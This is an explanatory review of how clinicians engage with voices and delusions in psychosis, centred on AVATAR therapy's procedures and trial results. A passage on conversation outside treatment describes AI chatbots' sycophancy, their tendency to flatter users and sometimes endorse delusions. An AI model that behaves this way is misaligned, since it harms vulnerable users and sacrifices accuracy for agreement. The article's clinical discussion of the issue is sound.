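# When engaging with voices and delusions helps, and when it harms

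## What are voices and delusions, and what counts as engaging with them?

Psychosis is a group of symptoms in which a person partly loses contact with reality. It can occur with schizophrenia, bipolar disorder, severe depression or dementia, and with lack of sleep or drug use. *Understanding Psychosis*, a guide from the US National Institute of Mental Health, estimates that between 15 and 100 people in every 100,000 develop it each year. Schizophrenia alone affects about 23 million people, or 1 in 345 worldwide, according to the World Health Organization's fact sheet *Schizophrenia* (2025). Treatment usually includes antipsychotic medication, but roughly 20 to 35% of patients with schizophrenia and related disorders get no meaningful improvement from it (Opper, Henges and colleagues, 2026, *Audio Visual Assisted Therapy Aid for Refractory Auditory Hallucinations (AVATAR) therapy*). This is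 a large part of why clinicians want psychological treatments as well.

Anyone who talks with a person who has voices or delusions, two symptoms of psychosis, has to decide whether to discuss them and, if so, how. Some therapies engage with them deliberately. In AVATAR therapy, for example, the patient talks to a digital face and voice that resemble the distressing voice, while the therapist speaks its lines. People also discuss their voices and delusions with AI chatbots, which have no treatment plan.

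### An experience and a belief

Clinically, a voice is an auditory verbal hallucination, meaning speech that a person hears with no outside source. About 70% of people with schizophrenia and related disorders hear voices at some point, and some people with depression, post-traumatic stress disorder or no disorder also do. *Mediators of negative content and voice‐related distress in a diverse sample* repeats the British Psychological Society's estimate that up to 10% of the population will hear a voice at some time in their lives. Many voices threaten or insult, but Opper and colleagues point out that others are helpful or encouraging. A voice becomes a clinical matter mainly when the person finds it intrusive, hostile or impossible to control.

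A delusion is a false belief that a person holds with strong conviction despite contrary evidence, and that the person's community does not share. The two main diagnostic manuals define it slightly differently. According to *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026), the American manual, DSM-5-TR, requires a fixed belief that does not change in response to conflicting evidence, and the international manual, ICD-11, adds that the belief must not be normal in the person's culture. Without that addition, many ordinary religious beliefs might count as delusions. It can be hard to tell whether a belief is false, since a clinician can seldom check whether a patient's neighbours really do dislike him, and some patients who fear other people have good reason to.

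Voices and delusions need different handling because a voice is an experience and a delusion is a claim. A person who hears a voice really does hear it, so telling him that no one is speaking does not stop it. But how he answers the voice and what he takes it to mean can change. A delusion usually implies something about the world (that strangers will attack, that the food contains poison), and the person can sometimes compare it with what happens. In practice the two overlap. A person who hears a voice warn of danger takes the warning as evidence of danger. A belief about the voice itself, such as the belief that it is all-powerful (omnipotence), may also be as fixed as any other delusion.

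### The cognitive account of distress

Most talking therapies for these symptoms rest on a cognitive account. In this account, distress depends more on what the person believes about the experience than on the experience itself, and avoidance maintains the belief because the person never sees what would have happened without the avoidance.

Martin, an invented patient, is 41 and lives alone. Several times a day he hears a man's voice telling him that people are waiting outside and will hurt him if he leaves the flat. Martin believes that the speaker can see the street and is never wrong, so he keeps the curtains closed and has his shopping delivered. Each evening he is unharmed, which could count as evidence against the warning, but he concludes that staying in has saved him. If he blamed the same words on bad sleep, he might find them unpleasant and still walk to the shop.

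The part about belief goes back to *The omnipotence of voices* (Chadwick and Birchwood, 1994), an interview study of 26 patients whose voices had persisted despite medication. All 26 believed their voices were all-powerful and all-knowing. Every patient who thought a voice meant them harm feared and resisted it, while those who thought a voice was kind sought it out. What the voices said cannot fully explain these reactions, because in 31% of cases the patient's belief about the voice did not fit its content.

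Later and larger studies found similar results. *The relationship between appraisals of voices (auditory verbal hallucinations) and distress* (2021) pooled 28 studies with 1,497 participants. Beliefs that a voice was malevolent, powerful or intrusive correlated with distress at between 0.30 and 0.50, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Seeing the voice as dominant correlated at 0.58, which means it was associated with about a third of the variation in distress (0.58 squared), a lot for one belief. These correlations don't show whether the belief causes the distress, since a frightened person may come to think the voice more powerful. Sheaves, Johns and colleagues (2023), in *Listening to and Believing Derogatory and Threatening Voices*, surveyed 591 patients with hostile voices and found that 52% believed them most or all of the time. Those who believed them more were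 more anxious and depressed, and feeling too worn down to resist was closely associated with both listening and believing.

Researchers study avoidance under the term safety behaviours, meaning things a person does to prevent a harm they expect, such as staying indoors or scanning the street for pursuers. In *Safety behaviors maintain persecutory ideation in individuals with psychotic disorders*, Schönig, Lincoln and Krkovic (2026) prompted 64 patients by smartphone ten times a day for a week. When patients reported more safety behaviours at one prompt, they tended to report more persecutory ideas at the next, and the reverse also held. The links were weak (standardised coefficients of 0.13 and 0.16, where 1 would be very strong), and something else, such as a bad afternoon, could have caused both.

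A small experiment gives better evidence on cause. In *Virtual reality in the treatment of persecutory delusions*, 30 patients spent half an hour in simulated social situations, and researchers randomly assigned some of them to drop their defences and test what they feared. This reduced conviction in the delusion by 22% compared with just being in the same situations. The account therefore has decent support on beliefs but less on avoidance, where most of the evidence is still correlational.

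### Four ways of engaging, and avoiding the subject

Suppose Martin tells someone about the voice and the people outside. The listener can engage with what he says in four ways, or avoid the subject.

| Response | What the speaker does | A line to Martin |
|---|---|---|
| Enact | Speaks the content of the voice or delusion in a role that both sides know to be a role | (A therapist, in the part of the voice) "You won't last five minutes out there." |
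| Examine | Explores and tests the belief with him without declaring it true or false at the outset | "What have you noticed that tells you they're there, and could it mean anything else?" |
| Endorse | Treats the delusion as true, or adds detail to it | "You're right to stay in. They've probably got someone at the back door too." |
| Confront | Tells him directly that the belief is false | "Nobody is waiting for you. That's your illness." |
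| Avoid the subject | Does not take up the content | "Let's leave that for today. How's your appetite?" |

The same words can be enactment or endorsement, depending on whether both people know that one of them is playing a part. "You won't last five minutes out there" is enactment when Martin has agreed to the exercise and knows that the therapist is speaking. If a friend says it and means it, the friend is endorsing the delusion. An enactment ends if the patient loses track of the fact that the therapist is playing a part, whatever the therapist intends.

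A therapist can also sympathise with a fear without endorsing the belief behind it. Freeman (2026), in *Helping Patients With Persecutory Delusions Find Safety*, describes a treatment for people who believe that others mean to harm them. He suggests that the therapist begin by granting that, given the voices and the panic, "it makes sense you fear what others may do". This lets the therapist accept the fear without saying who is outside. The therapist then asks for the evidence behind the belief while staying open to the chance that it is partly or wholly correct. Martin's therapist might next suggest that the corner shop may be safe enough in the daytime, and Martin could then go there to find out. In Freeman's view, the therapist never needs to dispute the delusion directly, and the patient never needs to agree that he has one.

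The line between examining and confronting is the hardest to draw, because a question can imply that a belief is false. In *How do psychiatrists address delusions in first meetings in acute care?*, Zangrilli, Ducci and colleagues (2014) recorded five psychiatrists in Rome meeting 14 newly admitted patients. One patient believed that worms were eating their body from inside, and the psychiatrist asked, "How do you survive then, when these worms eat your organs?" The researchers reasonably coded this question as a challenge. Of the 296 passages about delusions, psychiatrists drew out the content of the belief in 127, challenged it in 76 and explored other explanations in 41, so they mixed approaches freely within a single conversation.

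Psychiatrists may avoid the subject because they think discussing delusions risks accidentally colluding with them, a view that Zangrilli and colleagues describe as common. *Miscommunication in Doctor–Patient Communication* (McCabe and Healey, 2018) describes routine appointments in which patients tried to talk about their experiences and asked what caused them, but psychiatrists often did not respond, in order to head off a disagreement. One psychiatrist asked, "Do you confirm the patient's delusions or do you confront and challenge them?" Endorsing and confronting are both unattractive in that setting, but they are not the only choices, and the therapies with the best evidence mostly enact or examine these experiences.

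### How trials measure change

To test whether engaging with voices or delusions helps, researchers measure how severe they are, usually with the Psychotic Symptom Rating Scales (PSYRATS), which a trained interviewer fills in after questioning the patient. The part for voices, PSYRATS-AH, has 11 items, each scored from 0 to 4, for a total of 0 to 44. *Symptom Dimensions of the Psychotic Symptom Rating Scales in Psychosis*, which drew on 711 people's ratings of their voices, sorted the items into distress, frequency, loudness and beliefs about where the voice comes from. The distress subscale runs from 0 to 20 and covers how negative the content is, how much the voice upsets the person and how much control they have over it. Someone can therefore improve on distress while hearing the voice as often as before.

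The matching scale for delusions has six items and runs from 0 to 24, according to *Effect of applying nursing-based cognitive defusion techniques on mindful awareness*. Two items rate distress. The others rate how often and how long the person thinks about the belief, how much it disrupts daily life, and how firmly they believe it. Because only one item rates conviction, a patient's score can fall several points while they remain just as sure of the delusion.

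Because different trials use different scales, researchers convert results into an effect size, which is the difference between two groups divided by a standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread. In *Digital AVATAR therapy for distressing voices in psychosis* (Garety, Edwards and colleagues, 2024), patients who had the longer version of the therapy scored 1.60 points lower on distress at 16 weeks than the comparison group. The standard deviation at the start was 2.75, so the effect size was 1.60 divided by 2.75, or 0.58. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The raw points are useful too, because the effect size depends on how spread out the scores were. These patients' scores were bunched near the top of the scale at the start, averaging 15.77 out of 20. If they had been twice as spread out, the same 1.60 points would have given an effect size of 0.29. The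 confidence interval for the effect size, roughly the range of values that fit the data, ran from 0.02 to 1.14, or from almost nothing to a very large effect.

What a difference between groups means also depends on what the therapy is compared with. Usual treatment is the psychiatric care that participants would get anyway, normally including medication. Comparing a therapy with usual treatment shows whether adding it helps, but not whether the help came from the therapy's specific technique or from an hour a week with an attentive person. An active control gives similar time and attention without the technique being tested. Craig, Rus-Calafell and colleagues (2018), in *AVATAR therapy for auditory verbal hallucinations in people with psychosis*, used supportive counselling as the control, with the same number and length of sessions, and gave both groups recordings to play at home. The match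 was imperfect because experienced clinicians delivered the avatar sessions, while graduate assistant psychologists delivered the counselling.

Finally, good trials use masked assessors, interviewers who do not know which treatment a participant received, so their hopes cannot bias the ratings. Craig and colleagues held the interviews away from the clinic and reminded participants not to say which treatment they had been given. Participants sometimes revealed it anyway. In the trial by Garety and colleagues, this happened in 8.4% of assessments at 16 weeks, and an interviewer who was still masked did the scoring. Patients cannot be masked, because they know whether they have been talking to an avatar. Since the ratings depend on what patients report, their expectations can still affect the result.

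### Conversation outside treatment

A general assistant is an AI chatbot built for any task, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. It is not designed or approved as a treatment. At three in the morning, Martin could tell one about the people outside and go on for as long as he liked, with no therapist planning the conversation or deciding when it should stop.

Clinicians worry most about sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Au Yeung and colleagues trace it partly to a common training method, in which people rate a model's answers and developers adjust the model towards the answers that score well. Raters tend to prefer answers that match what they already believe, even when those answers are inaccurate. Because sycophancy is a general tendency, a sycophantic assistant will not endorse a delusion in every reply, but it is more likely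 to do so. Clinicians have begun to describe AI-associated delusions, which appear or grow during heavy chatbot use, whatever their cause.

A therapist who speaks as Martin's voice and a chatbot that agrees with him about the back door both put his fears into words. Under what conditions does such a conversation weaken the hold of a voice or delusion, and under what conditions does it strengthen it?

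## What happens when a patient talks to an avatar of a voice?

The British psychiatrist Julian Leff invented AVATAR therapy in 2008. *Avatar therapy for persecutory auditory hallucinations* (Leff, Williams and colleagues, 2013) traces the idea to two observations. People who hear voices say that helplessness is the worst part, and those who manage to hold a conversation with their voices feel more in control. Such a conversation is hard to keep up because the speaker is invisible and tends to repeat the same few insults whatever the person replies. Leff gave the voice a face and had a therapist speak for it, so that the patient could argue with something that responded and the therapist could make the avatar back down.

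Many clinicians thought this amounted to colluding with the illness. Leff and his colleagues replied that the voice is a split-off part of the patient's inner world, which the patient can't take back in if everyone refuses to acknowledge it. Their small trial did not test this theory. A more practical reply is that the procedure limits who takes part, who speaks, for how long and for what purpose.

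### Who takes part

For the second UK trial, Garety and colleagues recruited adults under the care of a specialist mental health team who had heard frequent, distressing voices for at least six months. The voices had to speak English because a therapist would have to reproduce them. The trial excluded people who were in an acute mental health crisis, lacked the capacity to consent or were already having individual therapy for their voices. It also excluded people with a profound sight or hearing impairment, or a main diagnosis of substance disorder, personality disorder or learning disability. About 94% of participants were prescribed antipsychotics, so for nearly all of them the avatar was added to drug treatment. The first UK trial, by Craig and colleagues, was stricter in some ways. Participants had to have heard voices for at least a year, and anyone refusing medication was excluded.

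*Optimising AVATAR therapy for people who hear distressing voices* (Garety, Edwards and colleagues, 2021), the protocol for the second trial, describes the steps for obtaining consent. Someone from the patient's own clinical team usually makes the first approach. A researcher then explains the study, gives the patient written information and time to think, and asks for written consent. Patients learn that they can leave at any point without affecting their usual care.

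### Building the avatar

In the first session, the therapist asks what the voice says word for word, who the patient thinks it is, how the patient gets on with it, and what was happening in the patient's life when it began. Most patients hear more than one voice, so the therapist and patient then choose which one to work with, usually the dominant or most distressing. Of the 53 people who completed the therapy in the first UK trial, only 23% heard a single voice, while 56% heard between two and five (Ward, Rus-Calafell and colleagues, 2020, *AVATAR Therapy for Distressing Voices*). The therapy suits people less well if their voices are diffuse and have no personality, and the Danish trial excluded patients who could not identify a single dominant voice (Smith, Mariegaard and colleagues, 2022, *The CHALLENGE trial*).

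Making the avatar takes about 20 minutes. The software alters the therapist's voice, and the patient listens while moving sliders for qualities such as pitch and roughness. The patient then picks the closest face from a set and adjusts its shape, colouring and hair. The options include a devil, a witch and a robot. In their pilot study, *Computer-assisted therapy for medication-resistant auditory hallucinations* (2013), Leff, Williams and colleagues asked patients who had no image of the speaker to choose a face they would feel comfortable talking to. One man who could not bear his abuser's face spoke to an avatar with no face.

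Therapists treat a match of about 70% as good enough, mainly so that patients don't feel pressured to get it perfect. An imperfect match may also help in the early sessions. Christensen, Rydborg and colleagues (2025), in *Immersive Virtual Reality–Assisted Therapy for Distressing Voices in Psychosis*, interviewed ten patients and eight therapists from the Danish trial. One patient said a completely accurate avatar would have made it hard to know who was speaking, and was glad of the difference in those early sessions.

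### Two rooms and two roles

During the dialogue, the patient sits facing the avatar on a screen while the therapist watches and listens from a second room over a video link. In Leff's original system, the therapist clicked the right side of his screen to speak through the avatar, with the altered voice and matching lip movements, and the left side to speak in his normal voice. This lets the therapist insult the patient as the avatar and, a second later, help him reply.

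In the second UK trial, sessions lasted about 66 minutes on average, and the avatar spoke with the patient for about 10 of them, or roughly an hour over the six-session version of the therapy. Before the dialogue, therapist and patient review the week, agree on a theme and, if necessary, rehearse. Afterwards the therapist comes back into the room, and the patient rates how anxious they felt, how hostile the avatar seemed and how much it felt like being with the voice. They discuss what happened, including what the patient did well, and the patient gets a recording to take home.

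The therapy depends on the patient reacting to the avatar while knowing that it is a role. Ward and colleagues were struck by how naturally patients talked to the avatar while keeping it separate from the therapist. Most of the Danish patients felt that they were meeting the voice itself, but one also said that "you have to accept the premise that this is something we're playing". All ten had completed at least six of the seven main sessions, so we can learn little from their interviews about patients who found this impossible. Leff describes two patients who did not accept the avatar as their voice. A student kept addressing Leff by name, and an adolescent girl told him angrily, "It's a fake!" Leff agreed that nobody was pretending otherwise, and said that because she had made the avatar, she could safely try out answers she would not dare give her voices. The student benefited very little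 and the girl not at all.

A patient can know that the avatar is a role and still believe that the voice is real. One of Leff's patients, a financier, was certain that the devil had been giving him investment advice, which had cost him all his money. Leff spoke of the devil as real and encouraged him to tell it to go back to Hell. This comes close to endorsing the delusion because, although the avatar was openly a role, Leff didn't challenge the patient's belief in the devil. With patients who already suspected that the voice came from their own mind, he worked on that idea instead. In the first UK trial, therapists clearly worked towards this idea with 14 of the 53 patients who finished, and more tentatively with another 10. They usually built up the patient's self-esteem first, because raising the idea carelessly could make the patient feel disbelieved.

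### From insults to concessions

In the first two or three sessions, the therapist uses the avatar to speak the voice's actual words, however abusive, and leaves out only commands to self-harm or harm others. The patient practises answering firmly, for instance by telling the avatar they will no longer put up with threats. Each dialogue ends on what the therapists call a "win", such as the patient saying something good about themselves.

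As the patient gains confidence, the therapist has the avatar begin to concede. One man left the first UK trial after three sessions because he "didn't like it when the avatar turned nice", which he found nothing like his voice. Ward and colleagues concluded that if the avatar concedes too early, patients can feel that the therapist has not understood what they live with.

After that, the dialogues vary more from patient to patient. Ward and colleagues counted how many of the 53 patients who completed the therapy had clearly worked on each of ten aims.

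| Aim | Example of what the therapist says as the avatar | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Power and control | The patient is stronger than it thought | 53 |
| Self-esteem | It only repeats the bad things the patient believes about themselves | 51 |
| Plans for the future | The patient no longer needs it to run their life | 45 |
| Habits that maintain distress | The patient is easy to control while shut away from other people | 27 |
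| Identity and discrimination | It never considered the damage its words could do | 27 |
| Trauma | It never thought the patient would dare to stand up to it | 19 |
| Not taking the bait | Taunts, which the patient practises letting pass | 19 |
| Seeing the voice as part of oneself | It is part of the patient, there to keep them in line | 14 |
| Compassion for the voice | It was harsh to keep the patient on guard against danger | 10 |
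| Grief | It could not find the words while alive, but it is proud of the patient | 6 |

Two senior members of the trial team made these counts, mainly from therapists' session notes, so the figures show what therapists worked on and not what patients found useful.

Leff developed the main technique for building self-esteem during the pilot. He asked patients to have the person who knew them best list their good qualities. Speaking as the avatar, he then went through the list, asking the patient to confirm each quality and congratulating them on it. The avatar can also take back the voice's particular accusation. Ward and colleagues describe a patient, Chris, who heard "High-court Judges" condemn him for intrusive sexual thoughts. He came to accept himself as a person with sexual urges, and the head judge eventually conceded that there was no case to answer.

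### What the longer form adds

The first UK trial covered all of this in about six dialogues. In the second, Garety and colleagues tested two forms of the therapy. The 6-session form covers only facing the avatar, answering back and self-esteem. The 12-session form starts the same way, then turns to the patient's life history. Before each dialogue, the therapist and patient discuss whether abuse, bullying, discrimination or exclusion contributed to the voice, and they base the later dialogues on what they find.

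In the first trial's notes, the voice clearly mirrored a past relationship for 66% of the patients who finished, and possibly for another 15%. A patient called Sid heard the voice of his dead father, who had terrified him and made him feel weak. Over the dialogues, the therapist gradually came to play the father as a man who had not known how to express love, and Sid insisted that being kind did not make him weak. He later visited his father's grave to say goodbye.

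The researchers tested a short form because some patients in the first trial had improved a great deal within the first few sessions, and a standard short course would be easier to teach to more therapists. They also tested a longer form because, if a voice is linked to trauma, becoming less afraid of it may not be enough for lasting change. In either form, therapist and patient can add or drop up to two sessions.

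### An invented course of sessions

Martin, the invented patient who hears that people are waiting outside his flat, might go through the six-session form as follows. His therapist, Anna, is also invented.

At the assessment, Martin tells Anna the three sentences he hears most. He picks a gaunt face and a voice lower and rougher than hers. He says the result is about three-quarters right, and they stop there.

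Before the first dialogue, Anna and Martin agree on one sentence for him to say back to the avatar. Anna goes next door and, as the avatar, says, "You won't last five minutes out there." Martin stares at the floor. Anna switches to her own voice and says, "You're doing fine. Look up and tell him what we practised." He mumbles it, she asks him to say it louder, and she goes back to being the avatar. When Martin has said clearly that he decides when he goes out, she ends the dialogue in her own voice and returns to his room.

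In the second session, Anna, speaking as the avatar, claims to see the whole street, and Martin asks how many people are there tonight. He has never told her a number, and making one up would add to the delusion, so she drops the role and asks what he would like to say to someone who has made the same threat for years. He tells the avatar that it says this every day and he's still here.

In the third session, Anna has the avatar admit that it didn't expect Martin to answer back. Martin says the man would never talk like that. Anna steps out of the role to ask what the man would say, and keeps the avatar harsher for the rest of the session. By the fourth session, Martin finds it believable when the avatar grudgingly concedes a point, and the avatar goes through a list of his good qualities that his sister has written.

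In the fifth session, the avatar says it's easy to run Martin's life while his curtains are shut. Martin replies that he will walk to the shop on Thursday. He and Anna plan the walk afterwards with the avatar switched off, because advice should come from her. In the last session, the avatar agrees that Martin doesn't need it to run his life, and he tells it what he wants to do in the coming months. Anna then speaks as herself to discuss what he will do if the voice gets worse again. In the 12-session version, they might also have talked about a stepfather who used to lock him indoors.

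### Training, supervision and stopping

The second UK trial had 19 therapists: 12 psychologists, five psychiatrists and two nurses. They had given psychological treatment for an average of 11.6 years (range 1 to 40), and all but one had worked with psychosis for more than six months. Two had been therapists in the first trial. The others took a course and then treated training cases under close supervision. After that, they typically had individual supervision every week and met as a group every month. They shared audio from their sessions so that a supervisor could hear how they had played the avatar.

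Even experienced therapists find it uncomfortable to play the avatar. Danish therapists told Christensen and colleagues that some of the abuse they had to voice crossed their own boundaries, and one worried about saying something harmful. They voiced it anyway because they thought a milder version would give the patient nothing real to practise against.

The researchers also checked whether therapists followed the manual by having them fill in a checklist of its planned components after each session. On average, therapists reported completing more than 90% of the components. An expert in the therapy also reviewed sessions from 23 cases, and these ratings are more informative because the therapists were rating their own work. The expert's average scores were 80% for the short form and 77% for the long one, against a benchmark of 60% for competent delivery. In the first trial, Leff, who knew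 the method better than anyone, rated 64 recorded sessions himself, but he was not a neutral judge of it.

Home recordings are meant to help patients continue the practice in daily life. Craig and colleagues told patients to play them especially when they heard the voice. Patients in the second trial varied in how much they used the recordings, which Garety and colleagues consider a weakness of the method.

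Patients in the pilot could press a red button to replace the avatar with a tropical beach and soothing music, and the Danish version has a panic button that removes the avatar. Craig and colleagues ended the course of therapy if a patient chose to leave or missed three sessions in a row, or if the therapy seemed to be causing significantly more distress or a risk of harm. They could also finish early if the voices had been absent for three sessions. In the second trial, therapists who thought the therapy was making someone significantly worse consulted the supervisory team about ending it. Under the Danish protocol, therapists can pause the therapy or continue it in hospital, and severe cases, such as a suicide attempt, go to the trial's management group.

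### Headsets, motion capture and a pre-programmed avatar

Four of the eight trials that Opper and colleagues reviewed showed the avatar on a screen, and the other four used a virtual reality headset. The Danish trial, the largest of the headset studies, gives patients seven sessions over 12 weeks, then two booster sessions over the next 12 weeks, meant to make the benefit last. The therapist and patient are in the same place, and together they can move the avatar closer or further away. A patient who is too frightened of the headset can start with the avatar on a screen.

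A Canadian team increased the number of sessions from seven to nine because its patients seemed to need more time to consolidate what they had learned (Dellazizzo, Potvin and colleagues, 2021, *One-year randomized trial comparing virtual reality-assisted therapy to cognitive–behavioral therapy*). To make the avatar more lifelike, another trial used motion capture to copy the therapist's face and body movements. The second UK trial also offered sessions by video link during the pandemic, but 87% of patients came to the clinic.

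A small Polish trial departed furthest from Leff's design. It used one standardised, pre-programmed avatar instead of asking each patient to make their own, and the therapist joined the patient in talking to it. The therapist didn't have to play the abuser, but the avatar didn't closely match the voice the patient heard, and the therapist couldn't change its next line when the patient faltered. Garety and colleagues plan to try AI-powered avatars, which could respond to the patient without a therapist speaking every line.

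## How much do avatar dialogues help, and for how long?

In Leff's pilot study of only 26 patients, those who talked to an avatar improved by about five points more on PSYRATS-AH than those who had usual treatment alone, which was promising enough to justify a proper trial. The three largest trials since then found smaller differences, of about two to four points out of 44 at the end of treatment, and all three differences had shrunk a few months later. A fourth trial, published in September 2026, found the reverse.

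### Against counselling

In the first UK trial, Craig and colleagues randomly assigned 75 patients in south London to AVATAR therapy and 75 to supportive counselling. The patients had been ill for 20 years on average, and more than a third took clozapine, a drug that psychiatrists usually reserve for people whom other antipsychotics have not helped. Counsellors talked with patients about identity, past trauma and personal strengths, but deliberately did not address the balance of power between the patient and the voice.

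After 12 weeks, the average score had fallen from 29.6 to 22.8 in the avatar group and from 30.5 to 27.5 in the counselling group. When the researchers adjusted for starting scores, the avatar group was 3.82 points better off, with a confidence interval from 0.94 to 6.70. Seven avatar patients and two counselling patients had heard no voices in the past week. The avatar patients also believed less strongly that their voices were all-powerful. They were no better off than the counselling patients on depression, anxiety, quality of life or self-esteem. The self-esteem result is surprising because nearly everyone who finished the therapy had worked on self-esteem.

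By 24 weeks the difference had fallen to 1.55 points and was no longer statistically significant. The avatar patients had not relapsed, and their average was now 22.2. The counselling patients had kept improving, to an average of 25.2. Six of them now heard no voices, compared with eight in the avatar group.

Craig and colleagues considered two explanations for this. One is regression to the mean. People tend to join a trial when they are unusually unwell, and some then improve whatever treatment they get. The researchers thought this unlikely because their patients had heard voices for years and had not joined in a crisis, and because it would not explain why the avatar group improved faster. The other explanation is that counselling also helps, but more slowly. The researchers could not tell which was right without a third group receiving only usual treatment. If counselling does work,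 AVATAR therapy brought patients to a similar place about three months sooner. That is a smaller benefit than a lasting advantage, but it matters to someone who hears threats every day.

### Against usual treatment

The second UK trial, by Garety and colleagues, made the missing comparison by assigning 345 patients in London, Manchester and Glasgow to the 6-session form, the 12-session form or usual treatment alone. This design could not separate the effect of the technique from the effect of the extra attention. Because the researchers were testing two forms, they set a stricter threshold for significance than usual (a p-value of 0.035 instead of 0.05).

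The table shows how many points lower each avatar group scored than the usual-treatment group. An asterisk marks the differences that met the threshold.

| Outcome and range | Short form, 16 weeks | Short form, 28 weeks | Long form, 16 weeks | Long form, 28 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distress from voices (0–20) | 1.05* | 0.62 | 1.60* | 1.06 |
| Overall severity of voices (0–44) | 2.04* | 1.61 | 2.32* | 1.87 |
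| Frequency of voices (0–12) | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.62* | 0.89* |
| Delusions (0–24) | 1.85* | 1.24 | 2.86* | 3.41* |

Distress was the main outcome. The researchers had decided in advance that a significant difference at 16 weeks but not at 28 would only partly support their hypothesis, and this was the result. They describe the improvements as "maintained" at 28 weeks, but the data don't establish that, nor do they show that the benefit had disappeared. For the long form, the estimated benefit at 28 weeks was still two-thirds of the 16-week estimate. Its confidence interval ran from 2.70 points better than usual treatment to 0.59 points worse, which is consistent with either a lasting benefit or none.

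Patients who had the long form heard voices less often at both time points. The short form's reductions were almost as large but missed the trial's stricter threshold for significance. Their p-values, 0.042 and 0.044, would have met the usual threshold of 0.05. The trial was too small to compare the two forms directly.

The most striking result was for persecutory beliefs. At 28 weeks the long-form group scored 3.41 points lower on delusions, an effect size of 0.68, which Garety and colleagues say is about double what reviews of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) typically find. This result calls for caution because delusions were one of nearly 20 further secondary measures, and with that many, a few may look good by chance. The confidence interval was also very wide (0.36 to 6.46 points), and the first UK trial had found no significant difference in delusions at either time point.

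Other benefits differed between the two forms. Long-form patients reported better well-being at both time points, but their improvements in mood had faded by 28 weeks. With the short form, anxiety, depression and stress were still lower at 28 weeks. Only 58% of the long-form group completed the planned minimum of ten sessions, which would have diluted the therapy's apparent effect because the main analysis counted everyone assigned to it. The estimated differences were mostly larger for people who did complete it, but those at 28 weeks still could not be distinguished from chance.

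### The Danish trial

*Immersive virtual reality-assisted therapy targeting persistent auditory verbal hallucinations* (Smith, Vernal and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of Challenge, the Danish trial that used a headset. The researchers randomly assigned 271 patients and analysed 270. The comparison group had "enhanced" usual treatment, which was somewhere between the comparisons in the two UK trials. According to The Mental Elf's *The Challenge of VR for voices in psychosis*, a critical commentary on a research blog, some of these patients were already in an intensive two-year programme. For the others, the researchers asked community teams to add at least seven supportive counselling sessions. These sessions followed no manual and varied from patient to patient, so it is hard to say exactly what the avatar dialogues were compared with.

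At 12 weeks, patients in the avatar group scored 2.26 points lower on PSYRATS-AH (confidence interval 0.25 to 4.26). At 24 weeks, the two groups no longer differed in severity, Psychiatric News (2025) reports. The avatar group still heard voices less often, by 0.86 points on the 12-point frequency subscale, almost the same difference as at 12 weeks.

Smith and colleagues found no significant difference at 12 weeks in distress, in the perceived power of the voice or in how assertively patients answered it. This is awkward because the therapy aims to make voices less frightening by shifting power from the voice to the patient. Together with the results for the long form in the second UK trial, this finding suggests that the reduction in how often people hear voices may last longer than the reduction in distress. That may disappoint therapists more than patients. Opper and colleagues cite research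 in which people who heard voices gave priority to hearing them less, while the staff treating them cared more about distress and disruption.

### Why similar differences have different effect sizes

Garety and colleagues report an effect size of 0.52 for the long form on overall severity, and Smith and colleagues report 0.27. The differences in points were practically the same (2.32 and 2.26), even though the effect sizes alone would suggest that the British therapy worked about twice as well.

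The discrepancy comes from the choice of standard deviation. Garety and colleagues divided 2.32 by the standard deviation of scores at the start of the trial, 4.50, to get 0.52. The Danish figure implies a standard deviation of about 8.4 (2.26 divided by 0.27). This is too large to be a typical starting value, so Smith and colleagues probably used the standard deviation at the end of treatment.

Everyone who joins a trial has frequent, distressing voices, so scores start close together. They spread out by the end, when some people hear nothing and score zero while others are no better. In the first UK trial, the standard deviation in the avatar group rose from 4.72 at the start to 10.65 at 12 weeks.

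That trial's well-known effect size of 0.8 also depends on the choice of standard deviation. Craig and colleagues do not say which one they used, but dividing 3.82 by the starting standard deviation of both groups combined (about 4.9) gives 0.78. With the standard deviation at 12 weeks (about 9.3), the effect size would have been 0.41.

The next table shows results for all three trials, calculated with both the starting spread and the end-of-treatment spread. Two entries are approximate because they use a spread from another trial. The second UK trial's end-of-treatment figure uses the Danish spread of 8.4, and the Danish trial's starting figure uses the British spread of 4.5.

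| Trial | Difference in points | Reported effect size | Using the spread at the start | Using the spread at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First UK trial | 3.82 | 0.8 | 0.78 | 0.41 |
| Second UK trial, long form | 2.32 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| Danish trial | 2.26 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.27 |

Either method is acceptable, but comparing a number from one column with a number from the other is misleading. Garety and colleagues come close to doing this when they compare the long form's effect on distress, 0.58, with the 0.3 to 0.4 that meta-analyses report for CBT. Meta-analysts commonly divide by the spread of scores at the end of treatment, so the comparison probably favors AVATAR therapy.

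The choice also affects what counts as a worthwhile improvement. Garety and colleagues set their threshold for clinical significance at half a standard deviation, which was about 1.4 points on the 20-point distress subscale. The long form exceeded this with an improvement of 1.60 points. In the first UK trial, however, the spread of distress scores nearly doubled by 12 weeks. If that also happened in the second trial, the long form would have fallen well short of a threshold based on the spread at the end.

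### Against CBT

CBT is the talking therapy that British guidelines recommend for psychosis, so it is the most important comparison for a clinic deciding what to offer. In CBT for voices, the therapist and patient examine the patient's beliefs about the voice, look for other explanations and practise ways of coping.

A team in Montreal first made this comparison in a pilot trial, *One-year randomized trial comparing virtual reality-assisted therapy to cognitive–behavioral therapy*. Half of the 74 patients had nine weeks of avatar sessions with a headset and half had nine weeks of CBT. Three months after treatment, average scores had fallen from 29.6 to 22.2 in the avatar group and from 29.4 to 24.9 in the CBT group, but the avatar group did not improve significantly more. The reported effect sizes of 1.08 and 0.56 measure change within each group, including any improvement that would have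 happened without treatment, so they can't be compared with the differences between groups that the other trials report. Neither group's voices changed significantly over the rest of the year, which is encouraging, although the team had planned only three months of follow-up for some of the early patients.

Beaudoin, Potvin and colleagues published the full trial, *Virtual Reality–Assisted Therapy Compared to Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*, in September 2026. It assigned 136 patients with treatment-resistant schizophrenia or schizoaffective disorder to nine hour-long sessions of either avatar therapy or CBT. One week after the last session, the groups barely differed (an effect size of 0.06). Three months later, the avatar group was ahead by an effect size of 0.61, with a confidence interval from 0.09 to 1.14. The avatar patients had continued to improve, while the CBT patients had lost some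 of their gains.

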